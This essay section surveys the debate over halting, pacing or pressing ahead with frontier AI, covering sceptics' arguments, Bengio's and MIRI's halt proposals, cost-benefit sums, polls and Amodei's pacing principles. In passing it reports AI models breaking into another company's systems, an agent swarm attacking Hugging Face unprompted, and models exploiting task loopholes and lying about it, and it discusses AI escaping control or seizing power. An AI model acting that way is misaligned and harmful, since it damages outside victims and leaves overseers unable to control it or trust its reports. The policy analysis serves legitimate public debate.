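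### Real-world data, robots and money

Some sceptics have argued that models trained on text can never learn how the physical world works. In a 2022 interview Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave the example of an object on a table. If someone pushes the table, the object moves with it, and LeCun thought that no text explained this, so even a far larger language model would never learn it. Within little more than a year, language models were answering such questions correctly. LeCun still argues that language models alone will not reach human-level intelligence, and he left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that builds "world models", systems that learn to predict what will happen in their surroundings from video and other sensor data. His mistaken prediction about the table does not refute that argument, but it is a reason to be wary of claims about what language models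 will never do. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most forecasters had also expected slower progress over the previous 18 months than occurred.

A stronger argument is that some knowledge takes time to collect. Narayanan points out that the trials for a new treatment often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years, and no amount of computing will produce their results. In other fields, nobody could do much better even with unlimited intelligence. Weather, for example, is chaotic, so tiny measurement errors grow until a precise forecast for a day next year becomes impossible. Narayanan thinks people are already close to the limit in a surprising number of tasks.

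These limits apply much more to curing diseases than to causing harm. A drug developer spends years showing that a treatment is safe and effective, which someone who wants to hurt people does not have to do. The need for physical work probably still delays biological weapons more than it delays attacks on software.

Robots also lag well behind software. Patel's 2025 essay attributes this to poor learning as well, because people can quickly learn to operate existing robots by remote control and do useful work with them. On this view, the machines are good enough but lack a controller that learns as people do. If so, robotics adds little extra delay, since the advance that made AI good at office work would also make robots useful. Even Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will control robots that do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

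Progress could also slow if investors lose patience. Developers buy compute in the expectation of future sales. If models remain more impressive than useful, sales will disappoint, investment will fall, and compute will grow more slowly. In December 2025 Patel expected AI companies to be earning hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 without having automated all office work. Revenue has grown very quickly since then, so sales are not disappointing at present. Investment could still fall, which would delay new models but leave in place the existing ones and the data centres that run them.

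### When one system could be enough

The main reply to all these arguments is that a catastrophe could happen before AI spreads through the economy, because one sufficiently capable system in one laboratory could cause it. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano, an alignment researcher, sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year.

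The reply succeeds against the argument from slow adoption. Kapoor and Narayanan accept the reply's central point in the Knight First Amendment Institute's May 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, where they write that an attacker does not have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. The OpenAI models that broke into another company's systems in the summer of 2026 also did not need customers to do so.

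Kapoor and Narayanan base their confidence about misuse on the balance between attackers and defenders. For years, programmers have had automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone could download these tools, yet they mainly helped defenders, who have better access to their own systems. The two expect AI to favor defenders as well if governments and companies prepare, though they admit that the transition may be rough. But the precedent depends on defenders having tools as good as the attackers'. It is less reassuring if the most capable model is unreleased and either has been stolen or is itself the attacker.

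The reply is weaker against the arguments about missing abilities. To overthrow a government, a system would probably have to carry out a long plan that nobody could check in advance, against opponents who kept changing their behaviour. This is the kind of open-ended work that sceptics say models do badly, and having only one system to worry about does not make it easier. Shutting down a power grid is closer to what models already do well. So even if the sceptics are right about learning and open-ended work, their case that a loss of control to AI will come late is much stronger than their case that attacks on infrastructure will.

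Narayanan also argues that learning and tools limit what people can achieve far more than biology does. Since AI is a tool, people who use it could stay ahead of AI that acts alone, provided they do not hand over control. He thinks a world in which AI owns and runs companies would be dystopian even if the AI behaved well, and he wants policy to prevent it. His argument makes safety depend on companies forgoing automation that their competitors may adopt.

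### Resilience instead of a halt

Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to invest in resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. For cybersecurity, they propose helping schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies use AI to search their systems for flaws, and extending rewards for reporting flaws beyond technology companies' products. Against biological attacks, they propose better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other biological material, tracking of dangerous materials, and trials in which trusted experts look for gaps in these defences. These measures help whether or not an attacker uses AI.

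They oppose "extraordinary" government action, and judge how extraordinary a measure is by whether it acts on harms that have not yet occurred, restricts people who are not responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. A halt imposed by emergency order would do all three. They also doubt that restrictions would last. Controls on nuclear weapons are costly but work because the weapons need enriched uranium, while the main techniques for building AI are widely known. They estimate that models anyone can download or rent are at most a few months behind the best. If restrictions gain only months, society needs to be ready for when they fail, and a single discovery that made training cheap could defeat them altogether.

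This argument is strongest against limits on who may use an existing model. An international halt on training would aim to prevent the more capable model from being built, so others would have nothing to catch up with, but a halt in one country would leave developers elsewhere free to continue. Resilience and restrictions can also work together. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that government tests before release, if done well, could give defenders more time.

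Beyond security, Kapoor and colleagues want to reform the institutions that organise knowledge, work and government, including medical regulators. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) want more AI research to go into systems that help people work, and less into systems that replace them. These changes take years, so they suit a world in which the sceptics are right about the pace. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that resilience needs many agencies, legislators and local bodies to cooperate, and that the US government has a poor record of organising such cooperation.

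## The case for halting AI until it is shown to be safe

Bengio and colleagues also want society to become more resilient, but they expect AI systems eventually to become able to get round any defences. Governments would then need the power to stop such a system until its developer had shown it was safe. Others would forbid some systems now, and some want a halt that could last for decades.

### From a power in reserve to a long halt

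Bengio and colleagues reserve their strongest measures for "exceptionally capable" future systems, such as autonomous ones that could escape human control. They want governments to be ready to:

- license the development of these systems
- restrict how far the systems can act on their own in key social roles
- halt development and deployment in response to worrying capabilities
- require controls on who has access
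- require information security strong enough to keep out hackers working for a state.

These measures would apply until adequate protections were ready. A government could first keep a system away from power grids while researchers studied it, and halt development only if that was not enough. Small, predictable models and low-risk academic research would not face heavy paperwork. Regulators would concentrate on the few systems that companies train on billion-dollar supercomputers.

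The October 2025 statement calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus and public support for lifting it. More than 50,000 people signed, according to the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Bengio, Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who all co-wrote the *Science* paper, were among them. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Russell as saying that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Russell is right that the ban could end, but a developer with a safe system would still have to convince most scientists and the public.

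The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, wants governments to stop development earlier and for longer. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would halt progress before AI could automate AI research, potentially for decades. MIRI's *Summary* of its related paper on avoiding extinction describes how this might begin with a short pause, perhaps after an AI disaster had alarmed governments, followed by a lasting moratorium during which narrow AI could still work on medical problems. MIRI's researchers accept that their treaty would forgo useful AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, give up the American lead and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. An older plan, *Taking control* (2023), would have allowed frontier research only in a secure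 international facility that kept the risk of extinction acceptably low.

### How the argument runs

People usually make technologies safer by learning from accidents. MIRI's researchers think humanity could probably survive even very large disasters in which people misuse AI, such as wars or engineered pandemics, and could learn from them. But if AI systems permanently took control, nobody could correct the mistake, so developers would have to get any system capable of taking control right the first time.

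They are poorly placed to do so, because they shape a model's behaviour by training it, and the scores they use in training capture only part of what they want. A model may learn to follow its instructions literally without doing what was intended, or behave well in training but badly in situations the training didn't cover. Researchers can link some patterns inside a model to particular inputs or outputs, but they cannot say with confidence why it made a given choice. MIRI's researchers point out that developers have not even solved much easier problems. Users can still trick models into giving forbidden answers, and models still exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie about it. These failures show that developers' control is imperfect, but they are weaker evidence that a more capable model would try to seize power.

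Competition makes it hard for any one company to pause, because its customers and staff can go to a less careful one. Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race to superintelligence because he believed it would happen without him. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. Bengio and colleagues argue that AI's users face the same pressure, since a business or an army that pays people to check its AI's decisions may lose to one that does not. If they are right, voluntary restraint will not last, and governments will have to impose the same rules on everyone.

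The last step in the case for a halt is that developers should have to prove their systems are safe, rather than governments having to prove they are dangerous. Bengio and colleagues take this approach from aviation, medical devices and defence software, where companies must make the case that their products are safe. AI developers know their own systems best, and they profit from them. When the evidence is poor, requiring governments to prove danger would let a dangerous model go ahead without proper testing, while requiring developers to prove safety might delay a harmless one. Delay is the better mistake when the alternative could be irreversible. Governments would still set the acceptable level of risk, run their own tests and hold developers liable if their safety claims turned out to be false.

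The comparison supports a halt on release more strongly than a halt on training. An aircraft maker can build and fly prototypes before a regulator certifies the design, but a ban on training would forbid building the prototype. Supporters of such a ban can answer that an AI prototype, unlike an aircraft, could copy itself to other computers, and that one of the OpenAI models that broke into another company's systems in the summer of 2026 was a research prototype. The precedents therefore support a halt on training only to the extent that developers cannot contain what they are testing.

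The policies rest on these steps to different degrees.

| Step | Readiness to halt | Ban on superintelligence | Halt of possibly decades |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harm may be irreversible | Helpful, but severe harm is enough | Essential | Essential |
| Developers cannot explain or reliably shape their systems | Enough that tests can miss dangers | Essential | Essential, and research must be unlikely to catch up in time |
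| Competition punishes restraint | Essential, since companies could otherwise stop by themselves | Essential | Essential, between countries as well as companies |
| Developers should prove safety first | Essential once a system shows worrying capabilities | Essential, with public consent as a further condition | Essential |

MIRI also has to show that nothing milder would work. Its researchers argue that a licensing system would fail because regulators do not know how to align advanced AI either. Bengio and colleagues are less sure. They do not know whether technical work can solve the problem in time, but they note that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications at the time concerned safety, and they want companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on it. Someone who shares their uncertainty has good reason to want the power to halt AI development, but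 does not yet have good reason to assume that a halt must last for decades.

### What a delay is worth

A delay is worth its cost if the fall in the probability of catastrophe, multiplied by the loss, exceeds the benefits forgone. In symbols, a delay is worthwhile if

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* > *B*

where *p*₀ is the probability of catastrophe without the delay, *p*₁ the probability with it, *L* the loss and *B* the benefits forgone.

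The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose governments halt frontier development for ten years, and this lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people from 10 per cent to 8 per cent. That saves 160 million lives on average. Suppose also that without the halt, better AI would have led to new medicines that prevented 5 million deaths a year, or 50 million over the ten years. The halt is then worthwhile, and would remain so as long as it lowered the risk by more than 0.625 percentage points.

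Changing one or two of the assumptions can reverse the answer.

| Case | Chance of catastrophe without and with the halt | Lives at stake | Average lives saved | Lives lost by waiting | Worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10%, 8% | 8 billion | 160 million | 50 million | Yes |
| Low risk, useful research | 2%, 1% | 8 billion | 80 million | 50 million | Yes |
| High risk, useless research | 50%, 50% | 8 billion | 0 | 50 million | No |
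| Smaller catastrophe | 10%, 8% | 100 million | 2 million | 50 million | No |
| AI would prevent 30 million deaths a year | 10%, 8% | 8 billion | 160 million | 300 million | No |
| The same, counting 80 billion future people | 10%, 8% | 88 billion | 1.76 billion | 300 million | Yes |

Whether a halt is justified depends on how far the delay would reduce the risk, as well as on how large the risk is. Someone who puts the risk at 2 per cent should support a ten-year halt if the extra research would halve it, while someone who puts it at 50 per cent should still oppose the halt if researchers would learn nothing useful in that time. The time could be wasted if the halt kept safety researchers from studying the systems they most needed to understand. The best length could also be much shorter than ten years, because researchers might learn more in the first year than in the tenth, while the losses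 from waiting would be about the same each year.

People who expect AI to transform medicine have a strong reason to oppose delay. The backers of the 2025 statement reply that specialised, controllable tools could provide much of the benefit without superintelligence. If such tools could prevent 24 million of the 30 million deaths a year, the lives lost by waiting would fall from 300 million to 60 million, and the halt would again be worthwhile. The case for a halt therefore depends a good deal on whether developers can build powerful medical tools without building the general systems it would forbid.

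Counting future people favours delay, because extinction would prevent all later generations from living, while a halt would only delay the technology by ten years. This argument applies only to extinction or a permanent loss of control. Humanity could recover from a catastrophe that killed 100 million people, and in the example such a catastrophe would not justify stopping for ten years.

### Why prepare early

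Preparing for a halt does much less harm than halting, because nobody forgoes any medicine that AI might help develop until a government uses its power to stop AI development. To prepare, the government has to pass a law, hire experts and find out who is training large models. MIRI's *Summary* estimates that the technical, legal and institutional groundwork for a halt could take years. The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, more than three years after the European Commission proposed it. A government that started in December 2026 and took as long would have its powers in early 2030.

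Waiting for a disaster to convince everyone is risky, since the government would have to build its powers during the emergency. MIRI also warns that there may be no smaller disaster before an irreversible one. Until laws are ready, Bengio and colleagues want companies to make "if-then" commitments, which state what safety measures they will take if their systems show particular dangerous abilities.

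Preparing early can be right even if dangerous AI is unlikely to arrive by 2030. In the starting case above, the halt saves a net 110 million lives. If the chance of such AI arriving by 2030 were only one in ten, the power to halt it would still save a net 11 million lives on average. If governments also failed to use that power nine times out of ten, the average would be 1.1 million. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Bengio and colleagues think that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too soon.

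A government with the power to halt AI systems might halt a harmless one by mistake. Even if it never used the power, it might threaten a company for political reasons, and investors might avoid the industry because of the risk. Rules written years in advance may also address the wrong danger. Bengio and colleagues would therefore rely on expert institutions that can act quickly, and avoid fixing too much detail in law. This makes it easier to keep up with the technology, but gives officials more discretion that they could misuse.

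### Would the same argument block any new technology?

Nobody could have proved in advance that electricity or the internet would be safe, so requiring all inventors to prove safety first would have stopped both. The case for halting AI avoids this result only if the requirement applies to few technologies. Faulty wiring can burn down a house, but engineers can still make the next one safer. MIRI's researchers say that bans are not usually the best way to deal with dangerous technologies, but they make an exception for superintelligence because they think it is uniquely dangerous.

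The objection is weak against readiness, which doesn't restrict development until a system shows worrying capabilities, but it is harder for supporters of a ban to answer. A drug company can find out before it starts what trial results a regulator will accept, whereas nobody has specified what evidence would create a scientific consensus that superintelligence is safe. Without such a standard, the ban could last indefinitely even if the systems had become safe. Supporters can reply that the missing standard is a reason to wait, but they would then need to say who should write it and how.

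### Small and unmeasurable probabilities

Many specialists do not consider the chance of catastrophe tiny, which weakens another objection to a halt, that a tiny chance of losing everything can seem to justify almost any sacrifice. In a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Bengio put the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent that year, and Dario Amodei has put the chance of something going very badly wrong on the scale of civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent. According to Common Dreams, Evan Hubinger, who helps lead alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within the next decade above 10 per cent in September 2026, but considered the risk from present models low.

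MIRI's researchers argue that accepting even a 10 per cent risk would be inconsistent with nuclear regulation, which requires strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. But nuclear engineers can base their estimates partly on how often pumps and valves fail. There is no record of past superintelligences, so the figures for AI are opinions rather than measurements. They vary widely, and most of the researchers in the 2023 survey gave less than 10 per cent, but the risk is not obviously small.

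The calculation can still be useful. In the starting case, anyone who thinks a halt would lower the risk by more than 0.625 percentage points should support it, and a rough judgement may be enough to decide that. But the surveys and quotations are about the size of the risk, not how much a halt would reduce it. The objection becomes much stronger if the number of future people is very large. With a trillion lives at stake, any fall of more than 0.005 percentage points would outweigh 50 million deaths, and nobody can judge a difference that small. An equally small chance that the halt would lead to a permanent dictatorship could reverse the answer. The argument is more secure when it relies on a substantial fall in risk and on the people already alive.

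### What the public supports

Polls show wide support for requiring proof of safety, but much less for stopping development when people can choose something milder. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely US voters, who chose between pairs of policies. One policy was a ban "for the time being" on building AI systems more powerful than today's, until further research had proved that they would be safe. Voters preferred this ban to no regulation by 63 per cent to 17. When the alternative was "regulatory guardrails" requiring companies to take safety and security measures, 66 per cent chose the guardrails and 21 per cent chose the ban.

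The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) interprets support for a ban mainly as a rejection of having no rules. That seems right, but the wording also made guardrails attractive. The guardrails would require models to include measures to stop AI "evading human control", so voters did not have to consider that developers might not know how to do this.

In the same survey, 82 per cent of people agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they show they can control it, and 86 per cent wanted a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems. The off switch is the closest of these ideas to being ready, though the question did not describe how it would work. People tend to agree with statements presented without a counterargument, so these figures probably overstate firm support. The institute recruited its sample from people who had volunteered for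 online surveys, and gives a margin of error of 4.2 points.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, asked American adults to choose among four options for what AI companies should do. Thirty per cent wanted them to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. Evaluating a system's safety is easier than proving it safe, because the evaluation might find that it is dangerous. Eighty-six per cent supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published earlier that month, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

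Support rises when pollsters ask about a halt by itself. In September Data for Progress, a polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a regulator had set safety rules. Common Dreams reported that 68 per cent supported the bill and 25 per cent opposed it, with majorities of both Democrats and Republicans in favour. Many people evidently see no conflict between a halt and regulated development. In a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey of Americans, nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety was proven, so more than a third must have supported both.

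*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll in which 64 per cent of adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow". About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China.

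## The case for slowing without stopping, and the case for pressing ahead

Like the largest group in the Quinnipiac poll, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants companies to slow AI development but not stop it. In January 2026 he thought slowing down was fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back, according to Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*. By September he had changed his mind, because AI had begun to speed up AI research and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. He feared that a more capable swarm could do far more damage within a year.

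### Three steps and five principles

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Frontier companies give outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, the kind of access that employees have. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Without them, nobody outside could tell whether a company that promised to slow down had done so.
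2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support, since competitors are not normally free to agree to hold back their products.
3. Democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can check compliance. The United States would keep its controls on exports to China in the meantime.

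On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he added five principles for legislation:

- **Risk assessment.** Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, test the models. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use that presents an unacceptable risk.
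- **Evaluators.** Every frontier company has to admit them.
- **A speed limit.** For perhaps the first 60 to 90 days, a company may not use a much more capable model to improve later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait.
- **Pacing.** An agency blocks models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The speed limit is meant to prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor, which builds the next, without people taking part in or understanding the process. He thinks any company that did this would be reckless. A ban on all AI help with AI research would also forbid ordinary uses, such as filtering data and making chips run more efficiently, which companies have relied on models to do for years. A waiting period lets these uses continue with older models and gives people time to examine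 each new model before it starts work on the next.

For the fifth principle, Amodei had also considered limiting the compute that companies may use to make models more capable. He now prefers capability thresholds because a company can get past them by making its models safer, whereas a compute limit slows careful and careless companies alike. Michael Parekh, who writes about AI for investors, points out in *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) that the testing and pacing principles together come close to a licence to train. Amodei's position is therefore closer to readiness to halt than the word "pacing" suggests. But Bengio and colleagues would put the burden of proof on the developer to show that a worrying system is safe, while Amodei's testing principle seems to require the government to find that the risk is unacceptable.

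### What Anthropic has done and what it asks of others

Anthropic has started on the first step by beginning work with embedded evaluators. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company has also postponed pretraining of its next generation of models from November to January at the earliest, and paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better software for detecting misuse. Dozens of technical staff have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 others are following. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei calls this wait an experiment, and it is much shorter than the one he wants the law to impose.

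The rest depends on others. Congress would have to pass the legislation, other companies and democratic governments would have to agree on common limits, and the US government would have to negotiate with China. The White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but it does not slow AI development.

Other company heads have endorsed the general idea more readily than the details. On the day of the first essay, Altman promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI, in a message quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella agreed with Amodei, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on the day of the second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president,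 Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Companies would raise the limits as they proved their safeguards. But Parekh notes that the proposal includes no waiting period, no role for government and no means of enforcement.

People can agree on "pacing" more easily because the term is vague. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what it would mean in practice. A company head can therefore support pacing without accepting any particular limit.

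### Why slow down now, and why not stop

Amodei thinks the six-month pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because researchers could not have used the time well. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Slowing down to work on their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do cheat and attack, so researchers can study how this happens and test remedies. Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk.

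This reasoning is incomplete, because models in 2028 will presumably teach researchers even more than models in 2026. The best time to slow down is when models are capable enough to show how alignment fails but not so capable that a failure would be irreversible. Amodei evidently thinks that time has come. He may also be too dismissive of the case for slowing down in 2023. The signatories of that year's letter wanted shared safety protocols as well as research, and governments could have begun building the testing agencies he now wants without waiting for better models.

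He opposes a full stop as infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, people would lose great benefits, and he believes developers can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He thinks the risk depends on how carefully developers train, test and contain their models, and that with the right choices they can make it very small.

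Amodei also defends building frontier models in the first place, using an argument he calls a "race to the top". He argues that if Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and recruits people because of it, rival companies will copy the practice to compete for staff. This works best when Anthropic is in the lead, but he admits that being ahead also accelerates the field.

### The reply from people who want a halt

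The AI Futures Project supports most of the new principles but thinks they would provide too little extra time. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how long each measure would delay both AI that can fully automate AI research and AI that can do nearly all office work.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated office work |
|---|---|---|
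| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are the middle values of very wide ranges, and the second row rests on the generous assumption that the wait covers every small improvement. The delay grows over time because each model starts helping with research late, so its successor arrives late and then must wait too. Lifland calculates that postponing a pretraining run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities much less, by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues, though this is probably a slight underestimate.

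If these estimates are roughly right, the waiting period would provide only a few months of the year or two Amodei wants. The rest would have to come from an agency blocking models or from agreements between companies. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China, so a slowdown of a year or two could use up their whole lead. His plan therefore needs China to slow down too, either by agreement or because export controls leave it short of chips.

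The AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, and that this makes an international agreement close to essential. It wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused and seemed determined to race, the project would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. It disagrees with Amodei mainly about how long it will take to learn to align superintelligence, and neither side has a previous success from which to estimate that.

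Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts, without argument, that careful work can make the risk small. Mowshowitz also thinks the race to the top encourages other companies to join the race to superintelligence. That tradeoff is not worth making if even the best safety practices are inadequate. Amodei concedes that a company can lead by example from second place. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading in November to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement.

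### Does Amodei's position serve Anthropic?

A rule that slows every company protects whichever one is ahead. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when he published the first essay. His concern did not lead him to postpone the sale. Amodei himself says one merit of coordinated pacing is that developers would not have to sacrifice commercial advantage. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), published in the Washington Monthly, calls the companies' request for an exemption from competition law "a ruse".

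Karpf is also sceptical about the evaluators. Bank supervisors have power because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines, whereas evaluators invited by a company depend on its goodwill. If they earn a fifth of what the engineers beside them earn, they will eventually apply for engineering jobs there. If they earn as much, the money will probably come from the company's investors. The law that Amodei proposed two months later would deal with the dependence on goodwill, because companies could no longer send evaluators away, but the evaluators would still need to be paid in a way that kept them independent.

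Some of his proposals would be costly to Anthropic. He wants to let individual states pass stricter laws, keep companies liable for harm even when they have followed the rules, and allow an agency to stop Anthropic's own training runs. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent after it announced the delay, so investors apparently did not expect the delay to hurt the business much. His commercial interests are a good reason not to let him decide how fast is safe or when Anthropic should stop, but a weaker reason to reject laws that would take those decisions away from him. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, would also take them away from national governments and give them to a citizens' assembly.

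### What delay would cost

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most developed argument that delay would be harmful. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die unless medicine improves enormously. Suppose the average person has 40 years left, but would live about 1,400 years if superintelligence kept their risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. A 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years is worth 42 years, which is more than the 40 they would otherwise have. On life expectancy alone, people would therefore gain from building superintelligence even if it had almost a 97 per cent chance of killing them all.

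That calculation compares superintelligence now with no superintelligence ever. The choice between building it now and building it next year is much closer. About 170,000 people die each day, which adds up to about 0.8 per cent of the world's population each year. If the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent today, building it now gives a person a 90 per cent chance of surviving to enjoy the benefits. If it is built next year instead, that person has a 99.2 per cent chance of living through the wait, and will do better overall if the risk has fallen below about 9.3 per cent by then. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as safety research reduces the risk by more than about 0.7 percentage points a year.

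In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best course is often to move quickly until AGI is within reach, then pause briefly before full deployment. The pause comes late because researchers can learn most from it then, which is close to Amodei's reason for preferring 2026 to 2023. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. These results depend on counting only people who are already alive. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom counted all future generations and concluded that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

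Faster economic growth is a weaker reason for haste than better medicine. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones finds that under common assumptions people should not accept much risk of extinction to become richer, because extra money matters less to them as their wealth grows. Extra years of life do not lose value this way, so he finds that people might reasonably accept a much larger risk to gain them.

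Amodei takes this argument seriously. He expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Anyone who accepts his forecast should want a strong reason for each year of delay. But drug trials take a long time and specialised medical AI might achieve a lot, so delaying the most capable general models by a year would probably set medicine back by much less than a year.

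### Rivals, regulators and learning from use

The Trump administration has relied more on arguments about competition than on arguments about medicine. If China will not pause, as Bessent argues, an American slowdown would leave the world with the same technology but put a less trustworthy government in control of it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes Anthropic making a similar point, that a pause by one company would only change who was in front.

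*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that on 29 September Trump promised not to "stifle" AI, which he expects to eclipse the Industrial Revolution. Later that day the leading companies signed a White House accord that relies largely on them to police themselves. Trump's adviser David Sacks said they were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Huang said trust and innovation do not conflict, because companies earn trust through safety.

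Huang is right that customers will avoid products they consider dangerous, but that gives a company less reason to be careful with models it uses only internally, since no customer sees them. The argument about China is stronger, because it holds even if the danger is as great as supporters of a halt believe. But a lead improves safety only if the leader uses some of it to be careful. A country that is nine months ahead, for example, could spend three months on testing and still be ahead. The argument also assumes that China would not slow down in return, and nobody can know that before negotiating.

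A regulator with the power to stop training could threaten companies for political reasons or keep the most capable systems for the state. Political pressure is a real danger for Anthropic, given that Basu describes Amodei as a bogeyman for Trump's supporters. Amodei wants a clearly defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. Lifland also wants the government to have this power, but doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgements while the science of assessing risk is so poor. Pressing ahead avoids the risk that the state misuses this power, but leaves the same judgements to a few company heads.

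Finally, people learn how technologies fail by using them. Developers find out what users will try, security teams see real attacks, and safety researchers get better models to study. A halt on training would leave researchers with the models they already had. Ending the halt could also be dangerous if chips had improved in the meantime. If the world's AI computing power kept tripling each year during a two-year halt, developers would have nine times as much when they resumed, and might advance much faster than if they had never stopped. The halt could then become what Leicht calls a blunder, in which AI development stops and then resumes from a worse position. Supporters of a halt can reply that governments should limit chips as well. People can also learn from mistakes only if they notice and survive them, so this argument supports using today's models more than it supports quickly building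 much more capable ones.

### One incident and five responses

If a laboratory found that an unreleased model had attacked outside systems during a test, everyone would presumably want the laboratory to end the test, tell the victims and secure the model. The positions differ over what should happen next. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes another approach, in which developers agree in advance to stop certain work whenever a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities.

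| Position | What the laboratory does with the model | What other laboratories do | When work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press ahead | Repairs the test environment and continues | Carry on | When the company is satisfied |
| Pacing, as Amodei proposes | Discloses the attack, admits evaluators and holds the model back from release and from work on its successor | Check their own systems as if the attack had been theirs | When safety has caught up with capability, with an agency able to refuse |
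| Coordinated pausing | Stops related research and tells other developers | Stop related research too | When the models meet agreed safety thresholds |
| Readiness to halt | Stops developing and using it if the government so orders | Stop if their systems show the same capability | When the developer has shown that protections are adequate |
| Ban or long halt | Stops, along with all work towards superintelligence | Stop as well, in every country that has joined | When scientists and the public are satisfied, possibly after decades |

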